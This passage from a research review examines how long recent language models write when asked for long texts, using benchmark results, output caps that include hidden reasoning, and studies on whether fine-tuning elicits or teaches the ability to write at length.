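| Model | 1,000 to 2,000 words | 4,000 to 6,000 | 6,000 to 8,000 | 8,000 to 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
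| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.26 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote about as much as requested when asked for the longest outputs, and tended to write too much when asked for shorter ones. Their longest outputs were far longer than those of the commercial models of 2024.

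Several of the other models still have a fairly clear limit. The estimates below assume that the requests in each range average its midpoint. Ministral-3-8B wrote roughly 1,900 words when asked for 5,000, 2,100 when asked for 7,000 and 2,300 when asked for 10,000, which is almost exactly the 2024 pattern. Gemma 4 26B-A4B stayed at about 2,600 words throughout and Gemma 4 31B at 3,200 to 3,600. These three models had an output cap of 14,336 tokens, or about 10,750 words, so the cap is unlikely to be the cause of their limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at nearly 6,000 words.

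The models' stories scored lower on quality when the requests were for longer stories. On the researchers' quality scale, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, GPT-5.4's own stories fell from 79.8 for requests of 3,000 to 4,000 words to 59.5 for the longest requests. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 67.3 to 52.7 and Qwen3.5-27B from 47.8 to 24.6. Scores for human stories hardly changed (73.0 and 71.4), so the judge was not simply scoring long stories lower. Gemma 4 31B fell less, from 54.1 to 47.1, but its stories barely got longer.

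Older benchmarks can miss these differences. On LongBench-Write, the four commercial models in the table scored between 83 and 88 on length, about the same as LongWriter-9B after DPO. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.2, even though it wrote little more than a third of the requested length on the longest story prompts. Most of the benchmark's prompts are for much shorter texts, so a model with a low limit on output length can still score well on average.

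### Output caps that include hidden reasoning

Rajendhran and colleagues capped the commercial models at 16,384 tokens. That is enough for about 12,300 words, but reasoning models may use part of it for text the user never sees.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, set the same cap for 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and notes that for OpenAI's models the cap covers reasoning tokens too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 a budget of 24,000 tokens and reports that Anthropic's limit also counts reasoning and response together. If the reasoning uses up the budget, the software cuts the model off before it answers. Researchers chose these limits for their own tests, and the models' makers may allow more.

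A 12,000-word story takes about 16,000 tokens, which would leave fewer than 400 of the 16,384-token cap for reasoning. GPT-5.4's drop from 1.20 to 0.94 on the longest requests may therefore be partly due to the cap. The same could be true of the two Gemini models, although they were already falling behind on shorter requests. When reasoning is hidden, the length of the visible answer alone doesn't show whether a response reached its cap.

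### Models released later in 2026

The newest measurements come from tests of other skills that also recorded length. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models a set of ten to twelve documents about a fictional military crisis and asked for a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. The table shows how long some models' briefs were before the software cut them to that limit.

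| Model | Mean length (words) | Shortest and longest | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 101 to 3,798 | 39 of 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 2,247 to 3,576 | 10 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,701 | 2,255 to 8,141 | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 | 30 of 30 |
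| Gemma 4 31B | 1,663 | 1,458 to 2,089 | 0 of 30 |

Nineteen of the twenty models averaged more than 2,000 words, and half averaged more than the prompt's maximum. On this task, which had plenty of source material and twelve required steps, many models wrote too much, whereas the typical error in 2024 was writing too little. A content filter ended nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs early, which lowered its mean.

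Without the 3,000-word limit, and with no request for a long text, GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words and GPT-5.4's averaged 5,898. GPT-6 Astra's shortest brief had 5,794 words, nearly twice the old limit. The briefs met a larger share of the expert requirements than they had under the limit, and their overall scores rose, so the extra text was not just padding. GPT-6 Astra's lengths were fairly consistent across ten different scenarios, with the longest brief about one and a half times as long as the shortest.

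In the same test, the length of the visible response was only loosely connected to the amount of hidden reasoning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of five models from low to high, which multiplied their reasoning tokens by ten to a hundred or more. GPT-6 Astra's briefs grew only about 5%, from 2,260 to 2,375 words, and Claude Sonnet 5's grew about 47%, from 1,584 to 2,321.

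How much a model writes by default still varies a great deal between developers. In *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests how well models research everyday and work questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's final answers averaged 23,679 characters in August 2026, which would be about 4,000 words of English. Claude Opus 5 averaged 12,264 characters and Kimi K3 averaged 7,832. In each of the test's three pairs of successive models, the newer one wrote more. Claude Opus 5's answers were 62% longer than Claude Opus 4.8's, GLM-5.3's were 21% longer than GLM-5.2's, and Hy4 Preview's were 53% longer than Hy3's.

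None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Neither *MA-Bench* nor *LifeSearch* measured how closely a model follows a request for a long text. The most recent direct evidence on this is Wan and Chen's test of requests for 10,000 words in a single call. GPT-5.6 Luna usually came close to the requested length in that test, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually did not. Every model in the 2024 test had failed such requests. For requests of 30,000 words or more, the latest of these measurements are the 2025 *LIFEBench* results, which predate all the models in the table above.

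## Does fine-tuning reveal the ability to write at length or create it?

On the longest LongBench-Write requests, LongWriter-9B averaged 7,528 words, while GLM-4-9B-chat, which comes from the same base model, averaged 1,156. The base model may already have been able to write 7,500 words from pretraining, in which case the long fine-tuning examples only got it to use that ability. Researchers call this elicitation. Or the examples may have taught it something new, such as how to keep a long answer organized, on topic and free of repetition.

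### The case for elicitation and the case for teaching

The best-known statement of the elicitation view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and *LIMA* used 1,000. Bai and colleagues apply the same idea to length, concluding that existing long-context models already have the potential for longer output and need only longer responses in their alignment data to produce it.

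Fine-tuning could plausibly reveal an ability learned in pretraining, because pretraining data include whole books, and a model predicts a late chapter better if it uses the early ones. But in pretraining the model always continues text that someone else wrote, never several thousand words of its own, where a weak plan or a repeated phrase stays in the context and affects everything after it. Books also rarely begin with a request for a certain number of words, so they give the model little practice at writing to a requested length. Training on long responses may fill these gaps.

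The 2,000-word limit is weak evidence for either view, because a model that stops there produces no later text to judge. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability can look exactly like an absent one if researchers compare only what models do.

### Not stopping, planning and sustaining

To write 10,000 words, a model must at least avoid stopping early, plan enough material for the length, and keep adding new content that fits the plan. Fine-tuning might reveal some of these abilities and create others.

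A model that can already write at length should do so after a change that includes no long examples, whereas a model that has to learn the ability should need them. Most results suggest that fine-tuning reveals the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues got reasoning of about 20,000 tokens from examples cut off at 4,096, and *LongWriter-Zero* reached about 10,000 words through reinforcement learning without long example responses. Stopping at a requested length is harder, and this ability seems to be at least partly taught. The LongWriter models were hardly better than ordinary chat models at hitting exact lengths, while the training in *LARFT* improved this directly.

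If a model could make a plan of the right size without training on long responses, that would be evidence that fine-tuning elicits the ability to plan long texts. Plans that stayed the size of a short article until such training would suggest that fine-tuning teaches it. Ordinary chat models using AgentWrite planned long texts, but the prompt specified how long each part should be. Without that help, GLM-4-9B-chat planned a short article and added no new content when software blocked its stop token.

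Sustaining new content is the most doubtful of the three. If fine-tuning only elicits this ability, the late parts of a text should be good as soon as the model no longer stops early. If fine-tuning teaches it, they should keep improving with further training after the length has levelled off. GLM-4-9B-chat kept nearly its usual quality when AgentWrite began each part for it, which favors elicitation. LongWriter-Zero, however, learned to write 10,000 words without learning to sustain new content over that length. Rajendhran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge its stories, and the judge deducted an average of 15.9 points for drift and bloat, compared with 2.8 for a much smaller model they had trained themselves.

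In the same study, Qwen3.5-9B already wrote stories of nearly the requested length before reinforcement learning, which still greatly improved the quality of its longest ones. The training may have taught the model something new, or it may have made an existing ability more reliable, since reinforcement learning selects among a model's own attempts. Pretraining also matters, since further pretraining, mostly on books, improved LongWriter-Zero's writing.

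### How base models continue long texts

Nearly all these results come from models that had already been trained to chat. A more direct test is to make a base model keep writing. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) gave three base models with 8 to 30 billion parameters a single opening sentence, such as one about a baker who counted a different number of loaves every morning. The software blocked the end-of-text token, so each model had to write 4,500 tokens, or about 3,400 words.

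Within a few hundred tokens, the models began repeating themselves or producing fragments of web pages, such as footers, exam answer keys and translation tables, and they did not recover. A repetition penalty, which divided a token's probability by 1.15 for each time it had occurred in the last 512 positions, made the text fluent again. With the penalty in place, Ono Filho also inserted a phrase every few hundred tokens to start a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". On scales of 0 to 10, this raised an automatic judge's ratings by 1.2 to 1.4 points for surprise and by 0.7 to 0.9 for connection with earlier text.

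None of the methods produced a unified document, and the interrupted texts seemed to start over repeatedly. The judge had failed to detect some of this because it was given only a few hundred tokens at a time. When the software inserted the same four sentences in rotation, the models often copied their own earlier passages word for word, and the judge rated the copies as surprising and well connected.

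This is some evidence, though not strong, against the view that pretraining alone supplies the ability to plan and sustain a long text. One sentence about a baker does not imply that thousands of words will follow. A base model may treat the sentence as the start of a short anecdote, and blocking the end-of-text token then forces the model past a natural ending, as happened with GLM-4-9B-chat.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models much more text to continue from. The researchers cut human short stories at 40% to 90% of their length and had four versions of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them: the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

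One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics. The researchers turned each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story that dwells on one thing and then jumps to another scores higher than one that advances in equal steps. For 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, the human endings averaged about 0.105. The base model's value was 8% lower than the human average, the supervised model's was 15% lower, and the value after reinforcement learning was 22% lower.

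Fine-tuning therefore did not create this feature of human storytelling, and it seems to have removed some of it. The base model may have had an advantage if any of these stories were in its pretraining data. It also received only the story text, while the other versions were told to continue it, so the prompt caused part of the first drop. More importantly, uneven movement does not show that a story is well planned, because a text that wanders at random can also be uneven. The stories had fewer than 5,000 words, and a person had already written at least 40% of each, so the plot was set up and fewer than 3,000 words remained.

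*Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations* (2025) likewise found no major difference between instruction-tuned models and others in how well they kept a story's themes going. A base model can therefore continue a story for a while if it is given a good beginning, but these tests do not show whether it can plan a 10,000-word story.

### Base models with examples in the prompt

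Examples in a prompt can show a base model what a response looks like without changing its parameters. If a few long examples were enough for the model to write another long response, it would be hard to argue that fine-tuning creates the ability.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave base models a description of an assistant and three example answers, 671 words in total. GPT models rated the responses to 1,000 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the fine-tuned version. The base version of Llama-2-70B also scored higher than its chat version (4.74 to 4.67), but that of the weaker Llama-2-7B scored lower (4.33 to 4.47).

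Later tests were less favorable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the method on more base models. Only Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, both from the original study, matched their fine-tuned versions on the first question of a conversation. Prompted base models did much worse on the follow-up question, possibly because the examples in the prompt had no follow-ups.

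Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They generated a response with the chat version of Llama-2-7B and checked how the base model ranked the chat model's token at each position. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed mostly on stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and they differed less often later in the response.

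That agreement is less informative about long writing than it looks. The base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written, so the plan came from the chat model. Stopping also depends on a single token in each response, so two models could agree on 99% of tokens and still write responses of very different lengths.

The answers in this study were also short, averaging no more than 258 words for any model. Three 5,000-word examples would take about 20,000 tokens and would fit easily into the 128,000-token context window of GLM-4-9B or Llama-3.1-8B. BOLT comes closest to this test, since it put worked solutions in the prompt to get long reasoning, but it used chat models.

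*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), which studied short answers, found that a chat model's answers are longer than a base model's because each one combines several answers that the base model would give separately. With a suitable prompt, the base model wrote very similar combined answers. An article can grow this way by covering more points, but a novel cannot, because its later chapters depend on the earlier ones.

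Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models already connect instructions with their responses. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. When they fine-tuned the base model on responses alone, with the instructions left blank, it still won 43.3% of comparisons against a model trained on both, where 50% would mean equal quality.

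Fine-tuning on a single kind of task had a similar effect. A model trained only on poems could still answer ordinary questions in prose. A model trained on mathematics problems fully adopted their format only when an instruction closely resembled those problems. This may also be why the 6,000 backtranslated examples failed to lengthen responses to real users.

### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

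If pretraining supplies an ability, performance should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

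P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, but the models kept making fewer errors of reasoning. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems after training on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics problems.

When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems, it preferred the *LIMA* model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. An automatic judge can therefore reward an assistant-like style over the ability being tested. Most quality scores for long writing come from such judges.

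*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) made a similar distinction using another method. It defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from a change to its output layer alone. That change was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it fell short on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness. By analogy, a model may learn to stop later as easily as it learns a format, while sustaining a long text may be more like reasoning.

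These tests depend on what counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of a program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, the complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program may contain a prompt, training data or new parameters, all in compressed form. The hypothesis is that for many hard tasks, a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough. No one can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper bound.

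Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested pretrained models on grade-school mathematics, where the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs added little. They use this result to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, arguing that a small amount of information can bring a model to a high score even if the last few points require far more. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured the amount of change by the number of parameters trained, and found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

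Neither study tested long writing, but AgentWrite is a program in this sense. Its prompts and the code that runs them probably total a few kilobytes. They greatly raised GLM-4-9B-chat's length score on the longest requests, while its quality score fell by only 0.1 points. By this definition, a fairly good score on long writing has low complexity, given that model. However, θ here is a chat model, so the result shows that chat training had not destroyed the ability but leaves open whether pretraining alone had supplied it.

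### What a small training set can show

Fine-tuning on 666 well-matched long examples raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length score from 48.9 to 75.6. Donoway and colleagues explain why so few examples can be enough when a model already has an ability. If a model could respond in any of 1,024 ways and an example fits only one of them, that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty about which to use. A pretrained model has been trained on anecdotes, articles and books, and it could learn from a few long responses which of these to write for a given request.

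But if the 666 long examples average 5,000 words, they contain about 3.3 million words, as many as 16,700 answers of 200 words. That may be enough to teach a model how to organize a long article, as well as to signal that one is wanted. GPT-4o wrote the examples, so the smaller model could also have learned new skills from them. Self-Lengthen is better evidence that fine-tuning reveals an existing ability, because its long texts came from the model being trained, though a program had to guide the model through the expansion.

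The course of training may be more revealing than the size of the dataset. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length:

EDL = the sum over examples i = 1 to n of [ℓ_i − L_final]

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_final is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum estimates how much the model has learned that carries over to new examples. In the simplified models, successive examples add less and less once the model has picked up a format. But when a task has many separate components, there is a phase in which each new example adds more than the one before.

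This is harder to apply to long writing because the loss measures how well a model predicts someone else's text. Base models already do that well, even deep into a book, but how well a model continues its own text remains an open question.

### An experiment that could separate the two

A cleaner test would train two copies of one base model on the same long responses to the same requests. One copy would train on the full loss. The other copy's loss would cover only the choice at each token between stopping and continuing, so it would learn when long responses end but get no direct training in which words to write. Both copies would also train on the same short examples so that they could answer users.

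Human readers who did not know which copy wrote each text would then judge the passages between, say, words 5,000 and 8,000 for repetition and relevance, and the whole text for organization. If fine-tuning only reveals an existing ability, the two copies should write about equally well. If it also teaches the model to write at length, the copy trained only on when to stop should reach the same length but repeat itself or lose its subject. Repeating the comparison with 30, 300 and 3,000 long examples would show whether the quality of the late passages keeps rising after the length levels off.

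The experiment should vary pretraining as well. Researchers could pretrain one small model on whole documents and another on the same documents cut into pieces of at most 2,000 words. They would shuffle the pieces and pack them into sequences as long as the first model's, so that both models had the same context window, and then give both the same fine-tuning on long responses. The model pretrained on pieces should remain clearly worse at writing at length if the ability comes from pretraining on long documents, but should catch up if fine-tuning creates it.
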